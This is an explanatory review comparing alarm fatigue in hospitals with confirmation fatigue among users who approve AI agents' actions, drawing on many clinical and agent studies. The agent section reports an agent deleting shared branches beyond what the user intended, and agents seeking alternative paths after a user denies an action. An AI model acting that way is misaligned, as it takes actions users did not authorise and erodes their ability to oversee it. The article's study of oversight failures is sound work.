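# Alarm Fatigue and Confirmation Fatigue in Hospitals and AI Agents

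## What are alarm fatigue and confirmation fatigue?

People with alarm fatigue respond to alarms more slowly, less strongly or not at all after being exposed to many that needed no action. The term comes from hospitals, where the monitors around a patient may sound all day. Confirmation fatigue is a similar problem among users of AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, such as running commands or sending messages. Many agents ask permission before they act, and users may review these requests less carefully after seeing many of them.

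The most widely publicised case of alarm fatigue is the death of an elderly man at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston in January 2010. His heart rate fell over about 20 minutes, and then his heart stopped. According to *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), several low-heart-rate alarms had sounded before his heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. The Boston Globe's *Alarm fatigue linked to patient's death at Massachusetts General Hospital* (2010) reported that the ten nurses on duty also could not recall seeing the warnings that scrolled across three hallway signs, and that federal investigators concluded alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

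However, Kowalczyk (2011), who investigated alarm deaths for the Globe, reported that the crisis alarm on the man's monitor was off and that investigators did not say why. WBUR's *A Death Spurs Action At MGH* (2010) says it was turned off inadvertently and that the hospital then disabled the off switch on all 1,100 of its heart monitors. So the loudest alarm never sounded, while the lower-level alarms sounded but nobody responded. Only the unanswered alarms count as alarm fatigue in the strict sense, although people tired of alarms also have a motive to switch them off.

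Not all alarm-related deaths involve alarm fatigue. Kowalczyk and the ECRI Institute, a nonprofit that studies health technology, found 216 US deaths between 2005 and mid-2010 that involved a problem with monitor alarms. In 40 of them the alarm never sounded, usually because staff had not programmed the machine properly or turned it on. In nearly 100, manufacturers could not determine exactly what had gone wrong. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), attributes more than 200 deaths to a failure to heed alarms, a stronger claim than the investigation supports. A separate ECRI analysis of 35 alarm-related deaths in Pennsylvania found alarm fatigue in nine. An ECRI analyst cautioned that many of the patients were so ill that a faster response might not have saved them.

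### False alarms and needless ones

*Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (Klopfenstein, Flint et al., 2025) uses terms from the international standard for medical alarm systems. An alarm condition is a situation that the monitor classifies as dangerous or potentially dangerous because a reading has crossed a limit. The alarm signal, or simply the alarm, is the beep or message that announces it. The limit may not suit the patient, so a reading in the healthy range can set off an alarm.

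A false alarm is an alarm for a condition that is not present. In an example from Drew and colleagues, six of the seven traces of a patient's heart suggest a dangerous rhythm, but the seventh shows a normal heartbeat. They think the patient was probably moving an arm, perhaps brushing their teeth. A non-actionable alarm needs no response, even if it is true. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives the example of a brief drop in blood oxygen that the sensor measures correctly but nobody needs to act on.

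These terms are not used consistently. *Patient Monitoring Alarms in an Intensive Care Unit* counts false alarms as non-actionable, which makes sense for nurses because neither kind leads to treatment. But the two kinds pose different engineering problems. A better algorithm might recognise the toothbrush, but it would still correctly report the drop in oxygen. For the same reason, positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, can be high on a ward where most alarms do not lead to treatment.

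Under the standard, an alarm is actionable if staff would be expected to intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract a deterioration. Klopfenstein and colleagues needed a rule that a computer could apply to millions of old records, so they count an alarm as actionable if staff did intervene, for example by changing a drug dose or the breathing support. Applied literally, this rule would label as non-actionable any alarm that staff should have answered but didn't, including the beeps that no one recalled in Boston.

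### Why the definitions disagree

In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) searched 32 publications for a shared definition and found that many described alarm fatigue only loosely. They offered their own definition as a preliminary working proposal. In it, staff's repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms leads to sensory overload, emotional strain and gradual desensitisation or reduced responsiveness. This makes them more likely to respond late or inadequately, with possibly serious consequences for patients.

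Their chain contains a cause, a feeling and a behaviour, while earlier writers mostly focused on one of these. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses starts from the feeling, describing a form of sensory overload in a definition cited in *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality*. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* starts from the behaviour, a lack of response. Other researchers just count the warnings. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of warnings in clinical software and found only one that specified how to recognise fatigue, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in.

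The choice of instrument shows the same tendency. Michels and colleagues list 27 methods of measurement, but they count each use separately, so one questionnaire for nurses accounts for nine. Of the 27, 16 are questionnaires and six are direct observation, such as timing how long staff take to respond. The two can give different results, since a nurse could score as exhausted on a questionnaire and still answer every alarm, or feel fine and answer hardly any.

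Intensive care nurses interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described several effects of alarm fatigue. One compared it to human tolerance, with the threshold for alarms rising over time. Another said they would silence an alarm without checking if it had sounded continuously for days. The study also reports emotional exhaustion. These effects may well occur together, but a study that measures one has not measured the others. Halving a ward's alarms reduces the noise, for example, but Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is unknown whether nurses then respond better to the alarms that remain.

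The behavioural sense is the most useful because behaviour is what matters for patient safety. Habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus repeated without consequence, is one possible explanation of that behaviour and shouldn't be used as a synonym for it.

### Where an agent stops to ask

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) describes an AI agent as a large language model (the kind of text-generating model behind ChatGPT) combined with ordinary software that can run tools. The model cannot open a file or send an email by itself. It writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies the details, and the software runs the tool and returns the result. The model reads the result and chooses the next call. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes this cycle as repeating until the task is complete. An agent asked to fix a bug might read some files, edit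 one of them, run the tests, see a failure and edit again.

An approval request, also called a permission prompt, comes between a tool call and its execution. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, a customer-support agent is told to cancel order 123. The model selects the cancellation tool and fills in the order number, but the developer has marked that tool as needing approval, so the run pauses before canceling the order. The software cancels it only if a person approves the call.

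Most requests are more routine than that. In manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks before it modifies a file. A typical request is to edit a source file in the user's project, and the user can see the change afterwards and undo it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also gives a dangerous example, adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An action like this, which goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised, is called overreach.

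The two kinds of request can look much the same on screen. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, and that some offer no context at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a prompt to run a project's setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

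Confirmation fatigue, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue, happens when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention to what they are approving. The term "approval fatigue" is older than AI agents, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces it to the security literature. Rubber-stamping is the extreme form, in which people approve requests without judging their content at all.

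### What happens if nobody answers

Hospital alarms and agent approval requests are not fully comparable, because ignoring them has different consequences. A patient may get worse if nobody answers a monitor alarm, but an agent waits if nobody answers its approval request, so the branches stay on the server and only time is lost. For an approval request to fail, somebody therefore has to approve it carelessly.

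This makes the approval request safer in one respect, but the waiting also puts pressure on users to approve, because work stops until they answer and a yes gets it moving again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep going rather than growing trust. The study also notes that agents look for alternative paths after a denial, so a refusal may not settle the matter. Users can also turn the prompts off, much as hospital staff can turn off an alarm, and the agent then proceeds without waiting for approval.

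Medication alerts lie between the two. When a doctor enters an order on a computer, the software may warn that the dose is too high or that the drug interacts with another. An interruptive alert resembles an approval request, because the doctor has to deal with it before the order goes through. Going ahead anyway is called an override. Other alerts appear on the screen without stopping the order, and a doctor can miss them as a nurse can miss a beep. Medication alerts also differ from approval requests in that the doctor wrote the order and presumably believes in it, whereas an agent's user is judging a step that the agent chose.

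Alarm fatigue from such warnings is called alert fatigue. AHRQ cites the case of a hospitalised teenager who received a 38-fold overdose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the ordering physician to ignore the alerts. The software had raised a warning and a person could have stopped the order, just as a person can stop an action when an AI agent asks for confirmation.

### Approving, being right and catching the danger

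Three measures are easy to confuse. The response rate is how often people respond to an alarm. For agents, the equivalent is the approval rate, which is how often people approve a request. Correctness is how often the response or approval was right. The catch rate is the share of real emergencies that hospital staff act on or, for agents, the share of dangerous actions that a reviewer stops.

Suppose an agent makes 100 requests and two of them are dangerous. One user approves everything unread. That user has an approval rate of 100%, is right 98 times out of 100, and catches nothing. A second user reads every request and refuses only the dangerous pair, for an approval rate of 98% and a catch rate of 100%. On approval rates the two users are almost indistinguishable. (A third user could refuse everything and also catch both, which is why the false-block rate, the share of harmless actions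 that a reviewer stops, belongs beside the catch rate.)

So a high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue if most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, but the careful user in the example would too. The article's more worrying figure comes from a separate experiment, in which paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they were shown. Catch rates depend heavily on the set-up. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants reviewing an agent's actions approved 40.3% of the overreaching ones they saw.

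The same gap exists in medicine. Of the 22 reviews that Ray and colleagues examined, ten reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Six reported the software's sensitivity, the share of events deserving an alert that produced one. Sensitivity limits how many dangerous orders alerts can stop. If software warns about 80% of dangerous orders and doctors heed half of those warnings, the system stops 40% of the dangerous orders.

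A low catch rate does not establish fatigue either. People may miss a danger because they never understood the warning, and would have missed it on the first day too. Ray and colleagues point to a study in which alerts about drug interactions had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They argue that fatigue should dull the response to every type of alert about equally, so the doctors may instead have misjudged this type or found it badly designed. If so, making the alerts rarer might do little good and could remove some that mattered. Their proposed test for fatigue is a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences on attention. Nobody has validated the test yet, and few studies record how well people responded before the warnings piled up, which the test requires.

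## How many hospital monitor alarms need a response, and what do staff do with the rest?

Over 31 days in March 2013, Drew and colleagues recorded every alarm from the 77 intensive-care beds at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Monitors on 461 adults produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages on the monitor's screen, because the hospital had restricted sound to the alarms it considered clinically important. The remaining 381,560 were audible, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

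The study is better known for finding that 88.8% of alarms were false. That figure comes from 12,671 alarms that the researchers checked by hand, all for six abnormal heart rhythms. They chose those six because UCSF's monitors sounded an audible alarm for all of them. Alarms for these rhythms made up about 3% of the audible alarms. The researchers didn't check the alarms for low oxygen, blood pressure or breathing rate, so the 88.8% can't be applied to them.

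Four nurse scientists checked the alarms. For each one, they looked at ten seconds of the heart's electrical trace in all seven leads (a lead is one electrical view of the heart, taken between electrodes on the skin), then at the patient's other signals from the same moment, such as the pressure inside an artery. An alarm for asystole, meaning the heart has stopped, counted as true if the arterial pressure fell to near zero at the same time or the patient's record showed a cardiac arrest. It counted as false if any lead showed a heartbeat or the oxygen sensor still showed a regular pulse. When pairs of annotators rated the same 300 alarms, they agreed on 95%.

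The share of alarms that were false varied a lot between rhythms. It was 32% for ventricular fibrillation (in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood), 67% for asystole, and 97% for ventricular bradycardia, a slow rhythm. One patient accounted for 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms would still be false.

Many of the true alarms needed no treatment either. Ventricular tachycardia is a run of fast beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and the monitors raised an alarm after six such beats in a row. The annotators confirmed 502 of these alarms but set aside 334 from a patient whose implanted device had stopped each episode. Of the remaining 168, only 12 (7%) lasted at least 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment in hospital.

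All 12 long episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. Nobody can tell at the sixth beat which run will last, so an alarm that turns out to be needless may still have been worth raising. A monitor that waited 30 seconds would have spared staff the 93%, but Drew and colleagues consider that too extreme because by then all six patients were in cardiac arrest.

### Where the alarms come from

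The annotators rated the signal as poor in only 9% of the false alarms. Short bursts of patient movement in an otherwise clean trace caused many of the false alarms. In others, the monitor picked up enough information to avoid the alarm, but its software didn't use it. At least one lead showed a heartbeat in 91% of the false asystole alarms and in 94% of the false alarms for a pause between beats. The patient with 5,725 alarms had heartbeats that looked small in the leads from the arms and legs but were large enough to detect in the chest lead.

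Default limits caused another kind of excess alarm. One patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that staff already knew about, and the monitor raised 15,296 alarms for it. It raised another 15,433 for a high heart rate, because the patient's rate averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute and the hospital's default limit was 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour for six days.

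Some alarms no longer served their original purpose. The largest group, with 854,901 alarms in the month, was for premature heartbeats. When hospital monitoring began in the 1960s, doctors thought these beats led to lethal rhythms and gave drugs to suppress them. A trial published in 1989 found more deaths among patients on the drugs than among those on placebo. Doctors stopped treating premature beats, but monitors still detect them. UCSF had set these alarms to make no sound.

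### Why the actionable share runs from under 1% to 36%

*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) gathered 24 observational studies of monitor alarms. The share that called for attention or treatment was:

- under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care
- 20% to 36% on adult wards
- 3% to 13% in children's intensive care
- 1% on a children's ward.

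The type of ward alone can't explain this pattern, because adult wards did better than adult intensive care, while the children's ward did worse than children's intensive care. Each study but one took place in a single hospital, and only four met the reviewers' criteria for a lower risk of bias. The most often quoted estimate is that 85% to 99% of alarms need no clinical intervention. It appeared in a 2013 alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*.

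The figures vary partly because researchers count different things. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed patients at a children's hospital. They counted an alarm as actionable if it was valid and led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have done so but staff missed or misread it. For *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) studied a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. They counted an alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse walked into the room within 90 seconds. That definition takes the nurses' judgement as correct, so the figure can't show whether they ignored the right alarms.

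| Study and setting | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drew and colleagues, adult intensive care | True ventricular tachycardia lasting 30 seconds or more | 0.3% of ventricular tachycardia alarms |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's intensive care | Led to treatment or consultation, or should have | 12.9% of alarms about the patient's condition |
| Bonafide and colleagues, children's ward | The same | 1.0% of alarms about the patient's condition |
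| Joshi and colleagues, newborn intensive care | A nurse entered within 90 seconds | 26% of critical alarms raised with no nurse in the room |

Differences in definition explain only part of the variation. Bonafide and colleagues applied one rule in one hospital and still found a thirteenfold difference between children in intensive care, who had heart or lung failure, and children on the ward.

They also judged whether the same alarms were valid, meaning that the monitor had correctly identified the patient's state. In intensive care, 76% were valid but only 13% were actionable. The gap was widest for heart-rate alarms, which sound when the rate goes outside set limits. In intensive care, 95% of these were valid and 1% actionable, and on the ward 87% were valid and none was actionable. Alarms for less critical rhythm disturbances, which depend on software recognising a rhythm, were mostly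 false, with only 3% valid in intensive care and 9% on the ward.

This helps explain why some figures seem to conflict. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and another in which monitors had properly triggered only 16.9%. A hospital's monitors will look faulty if it counts mostly rhythm alarms, but accurate with badly chosen limits if it counts mostly heart-rate alarms.

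More recent data from emergency departments include a third kind, the technical alarm, which sounds when the monitor can't get a reading, for example because an electrode has come loose. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analyzed 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish departments. About 85% were technical. The two larger departments averaged an alarm every 30 seconds. The researchers couldn't establish how many alarms were true. Technical alarms don't fit neatly into any of these definitions because they don't indicate danger to the patient, but someone has to fix the sensor or the monitor will miss the next danger.

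### Widening, silencing and switching off

Nurses can often stop a needless alarm from recurring by changing the limit that triggers it. Lu and colleagues interviewed 15 intensive care nurses in Taiwan. One followed the standard settings at first but learned with experience to set wider limits for stable patients, though not for those in critical danger. Another described ignoring an alarm that rang too often and resetting it later. If it then kept ringing outside the adjusted range, the nurse suspected a real problem.

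It is unclear how often nurses make such changes. At UCSF they often left the defaults in place, and the Swedish staff said they rarely adapted limits to individual patients. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (Hohenwallner, Ufelmann and colleagues, 2025), 83% of the nurses surveyed in Munich said they always checked the limits at the start of a shift. But they may not have changed the limits they checked, and people tend to overstate good habits in surveys.

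Counts of silenced alarms are hard to interpret. In the Dutch unit, nurses paused 23% of critical alarms when they were in the room and 7% when they were elsewhere. A nurse beside the baby can already see what is happening and loses little by pausing the alarm. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that staff silenced 33% of lower-priority oxygen alarms, while the other 67% stopped without anyone silencing them. The monitor's archive didn't show whether a nurse had turned up the oxygen or moved the baby in the meantime.

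*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that observers saw intensive care nurses respond ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before a training programme. The nurses silenced these alarms, ignored them, answered late or turned them off without looking for the cause. This single category hides a large difference in risk, because the monitor keeps working after a late answer but not after the alarm is turned off.

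Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, reviewed 13 studies published between 2015 and 2025. In one source, 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to alarms being silenced or ignored. This figure doesn't measure what share of alarms were silenced or ignored. The review also describes a patient whose alarms staff turned off after surgery and never turned back on. Nobody noticed that the patient was struggling to breathe, and the patient died. The reviewers included studies regardless of methodological quality, so the review is better evidence that these behaviours occur than of how common they are.

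### Choosing which alarms to answer

The Dutch study shows most clearly how nurses choose which alarms to answer. Joshi and colleagues pointed cameras at the doors of ten infants' rooms for 2,369 hours. The monitors and ventilators raised 5,967 critical alarms in that time, all of which were sent to handheld devices the nurses carried. A nurse was already in the room for a median of 34% of the alarms. When no nurse was there, one arrived within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms, typically after 55 seconds.

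Nurses responded to 26% of critical alarms, and their responses varied with the alarm and the infant. Compared with a low-oxygen alarm, the odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow heart rate and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. Nurses were also more likely to come the longer an alarm lasted. Differences between the infants explained 30% of the variation in responses. Nurses were less likely to come for babies with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen often dips, and more likely to come for babies with a serious infection or bleeding in the brain.

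Many alarms also ended before anyone could have reached the room. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, and the median slow-heart alarm lasted six. Only 23% of the nurses surveyed said they go to the room immediately. They look at the handheld first, then check the waveforms on another screen and consider what they know about the baby. They seldom answer the lower-priority alarms but wanted to keep them because they found the information useful.

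The study didn't examine what happened to the infants after unanswered alarms, so its findings don't prove that the nurses chose well. A wrong choice could be serious, since earlier research linked low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute in very premature babies to death and disability. The nurses also thought they were slower to answer critical alarms while caring for another baby or preparing medication, which are reasons for delay unrelated to how they judged the alarm.

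### Do needless alarms slow the response to the next one?

If alarm fatigue affects behaviour, nurses should respond more slowly after hearing many alarms that needed no response. Bonafide and colleagues tested this by filming 36 nurses and 40 children for 210 hours, with up to six cameras in each patient's room. They recorded 5,070 alarms. For each potentially critical alarm that sounded with no clinician in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They also counted the non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

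| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The raw data from the ward show a less regular pattern. The median response took 9.8 minutes in the group with the fewest prior alarms and 8.3 minutes in the group with the most, so the typical response was no slower after a heavy load. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18 minutes in the first group and at least 58 minutes in the second. The second group had only 58 alarms, and a few patients may account for much of the delay.

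The sample was too small to adjust for how ill the children were or how busy and experienced the nurses were. Any of these could produce the same pattern without fatigue. An overstretched nurse, for instance, has less time to fix a loose sensor and less time to answer alarms, so alarms accumulate and responses slow down. A nurse may also have learned, correctly, that a particular child's alarms rarely signal a problem. The researchers had deliberately approached nurses whose patients had high alarm rates, and they filmed only on weekdays during the day. Four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

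Bonafide's team then ran a larger study on one unit of the same hospital, with 38 nurses, 100 children and 551 hours of video. This time they could adjust for other factors, and the effect disappeared. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours did not affect response time. Other things did:

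- Nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms.
- They took 3.5 minutes if they had a single patient and 10.6 if they had more than two.
- They took 5.5 minutes if the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention and 10.7 if not.
- They took 6.3 minutes if no family member was in the room and 11.7 if one was.

Only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were actionable. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses answered these in under a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for alarms in general. Bonafide takes this as a sign that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alarms would matter. That may well be true, but 50 alarms is a small number, and response time may have affected which alarms were counted as actionable. If a nurse arrives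 late and the child has recovered, nobody intervenes, and reviewers may then decide the alarm never needed a response.

The second study is strong evidence against a simple version of alarm fatigue, in which two noisy hours slow a nurse's response to the next alarm. It doesn't rule out fatigue that builds up more slowly. Nurses with at least a year's experience took twice as long to respond as newer ones, 8.8 minutes against 4.4, and responses slowed a little with each hour of the shift. Years of needless alarms could cause both patterns, but better judgement could also explain the first and ordinary tiredness the second. The study also took place outside intensive care, so nobody has yet repeated the earlier intensive care result with proper adjustment.

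Studies elsewhere have found that the number of alarms has a small effect on response times. The *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* describes an adult ward where nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to respond to those with the fewest. The number of false alarms made no difference. In the Swedish emergency departments, staff confirmed severe alarms after a median of 11 seconds. Johansson and colleagues estimate that 128 extra alarms an hour added one second to that time, an increase that would roughly double the load in one of the larger departments. For less severe alarms, the median was 132 seconds, and about five extra alarms an hour added a second. This suggests that when alarms increase, staff still respond quickly to the most urgent ones and let the others wait. However, staff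 can confirm an alarm by pressing a button without examining the patient, and the researchers didn't measure how many alarms each nurse had heard.

### What questionnaires measure

Staff tend to report more fatigue in surveys than the response times would suggest. Hohenwallner and colleagues gave 70 intensive care nurses in Munich the Charité Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire, which has nine items and a maximum score of 36. The 59 who completed every item averaged 17.7. The researchers call this moderate to high, although it is just below the middle of the scale.

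Five of the items concern effects on the nurse, such as headaches or poor concentration. The other four are mostly about the ward, and their internal consistency, a measure of whether items capture the same thing, was 0.53, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The item that added most to the average score was about whether the ward regularly updates and shares its instructions for handling alarms. A rested nurse would therefore score as more fatigued on a badly organised ward. None of the items covers how often the nurse personally leaves an alarm unanswered. The total score correlated moderately with the nurses' own ratings of their fatigue, so it probably captures some of the strain they feel, but the researchers acknowledge that no gold standard exists to check it against.

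### What the reports of deaths can show

The Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012, of which 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function. In one case, staff responded to the alarms of a man with a head injury only after an hour, when a critical alarm signalled that he had stopped breathing. By then he had irreversible brain damage. Doctors withdrew life support several days later, and he died.

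Reports like this show that unanswered alarms kill people, and sometimes how, but not how often. ECRI notes that such events are known to be underreported, so the true number is probably higher than 98. The 82% fatality share is probably misleading too, because hospitals have more reason to report a death than a late response that did no harm. Becker's Hospital Review's *11 most common sentinel events in 2024* quotes the Joint Commission's warning that its current figures, which come from voluntary reports, support no conclusions about relative frequency or trends.

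The totals also depend on what counts as an alarm-related death. Becker's ASC Review reports that a US Food and Drug Administration database contained 566 between January 2005 and June 2010, while the Boston Globe and ECRI found 216 for almost the same period. Neither total shows how many alarms the staff had already heard that day, which is needed to distinguish deaths caused by fatigue from those caused by a disabled alarm or a shortage of nurses.

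## How often do clinicians override medication alerts, and how often are they right?

Bonafide and Joshi needed cameras to see how nurses responded to bedside alarms. Medication alerts are easier to study because prescribing software logs each alert and what the prescriber did next. Researchers have used these logs to count millions of overrides. But the logs don't show whether the prescriber was right to override, so someone has to read the patient's record to find out.

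### What happens when an alert fires

Clinical decision support software checks an order against stored rules and patient information. Suppose a patient takes haloperidol, an antipsychotic, and a doctor orders ondansetron for nausea. Both drugs can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's lower chambers take to contract and reset, and a long interval raises the risk of cardiac arrest. When the doctor enters the order, the software looks up ondansetron with each of the patient's current drugs in a table of interacting pairs, finds the pair with haloperidol, and opens a window with a warning. Most US settings get this table from one of a few vendors, according to Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues in *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*.

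The doctor can cancel the order, change it (for example, by choosing another drug for the nausea) or override the alert. Many systems ask for a reason after an override. Here, "will monitor" would mean that someone records the patient's heart trace and checks the QT interval, but the order goes through whether or not anyone does.

A simple rule doesn't check whether the patient has taken both drugs safely for years or had a normal ECG that morning, so it can fire very often. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* cites a study in which more than half of the interaction alerts involved ondansetron and another drug that lengthens the QT interval, and doctors overrode 96.5% of those alerts.

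The reasons doctors record for overriding alerts are less informative than they seem. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found 177 different reasons on the menus of ten US sites, with as few as three at one site and 100 at another. At a Saudi hospital studied by Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, "will monitor as recommended" accounted for 33% of the reasons and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for another 27%. Both are promises of later action, and the entry doesn't show whether the doctor followed through or just picked the first item on the menu to close the window.

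### How often prescribers override

Most of the research concerns drug interactions. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found an override rate of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%). A larger review, *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), covered 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8% (73.0% to 86.7%).

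Neither figure predicts the override rate at a particular hospital. In the 2024 review, an estimated 100% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance (I² = 100%), so 90% is an average of systems that differ a great deal. In O'Sullivan's review, the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Villa Zapata and colleagues reviewed 34 studies, which found override rates between 55% and 98%, but didn't pool the results. The studies lasted from four days to 46 months and covered from 85 to 3.1 million alerts. The largest, at ten US sites, found that prescribers overrode 91%. The reviewers attribute the range of rates partly to inconsistent definitions of an override. Two papers in their table seem to describe the same 24,849 alerts from Massachusetts, but one counts 60% as overridden and the other 55%, probably because their definitions differ.

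The range is wider when other types of alert are included. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020) covered 23 studies of alerts about allergies, doses, duplicate drugs, kidney function and other issues, with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The 46.2% figure comes from a study at a teaching hospital and covers six types of alert. Becker's Hospital Review gives 73.3% for what appears to be the same study, but includes only allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts. Comparing two hospitals' override rates therefore requires knowing which alerts each one counted.

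*Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where doctors who wanted to override an alert had to contact a pharmacist, hear why the two drugs shouldn't go together, and get a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of the alerts. These overrides were at least deliberate, since nobody could go through those steps without noticing the alert.

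### The system with 38.7% overrides

One system, MedGuard, appears to do far better than the rest. In *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, Poly, Islam and Li report that doctors in the outpatient clinics of a Taipei university hospital overrode 545 of its 1,409 alerts, or 38.7%, in January 2021.

MedGuard's alerts were rare, at about 2.7 per 100 prescriptions. By contrast, *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found 323 alerts per 100 inpatient medication orders at two Saudi hospitals, where prescribers overrode 95% of them. The Taipei study of MedGuard looked only at drug-disease alerts, which compare a drug with the patient's diagnoses, so its result isn't directly comparable with rates for drug-interaction alerts.

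The more important difference is what counted as accepting an alert. According to the study's figures for each department, doctors accepted 643 alerts but changed the drug after only 72 of them, leaving the prescription as it was after the other 571. The remaining 221 alerts fall into neither group. About 5% of alerts therefore led to a recorded change of drug. If doctors elsewhere override 90% of alerts and change the order after the other 10%, their alerts change prescriptions about twice as often.

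The study also reports that 489 of 500 overrides were inappropriate, but that figure is hard to interpret. Two of its three authors judged the overrides, and all three list an affiliation with AESOP, the company behind MedGuard. In some of the published examples, the alert seems to mean only that a drug doesn't match the recorded diagnosis. One such alert concerned atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, in a man whose record listed an enlarged prostate and difficulty passing urine. Perhaps nobody had entered his high cholesterol. Overriding such an alert might leave the record incomplete without putting the patient at risk.

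### When an override is right

An override is appropriate if the order was right for that patient. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* collected studies in which clinicians used guidelines and earlier research to write criteria for each type of alert. Reviewers, usually pharmacists, then checked the patient's chart and the reason given for the override. They might accept an override if the patient had already taken the same combination of drugs without trouble.

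Reviewers within each study agreed closely, with kappa scores from 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each study had its own criteria. The scores show that reviewers applied them consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong.

| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46% to 95% | 63.4% to 100% |
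| Drug interaction | 56.3% to 95.6% | 0% to 95% |
| Dose | 82% to 96.8% | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 74.4% to 97.1% | 27% to 87.5% |
| Older patients | 2.1% to 87.1% | 14.3% to 57% |

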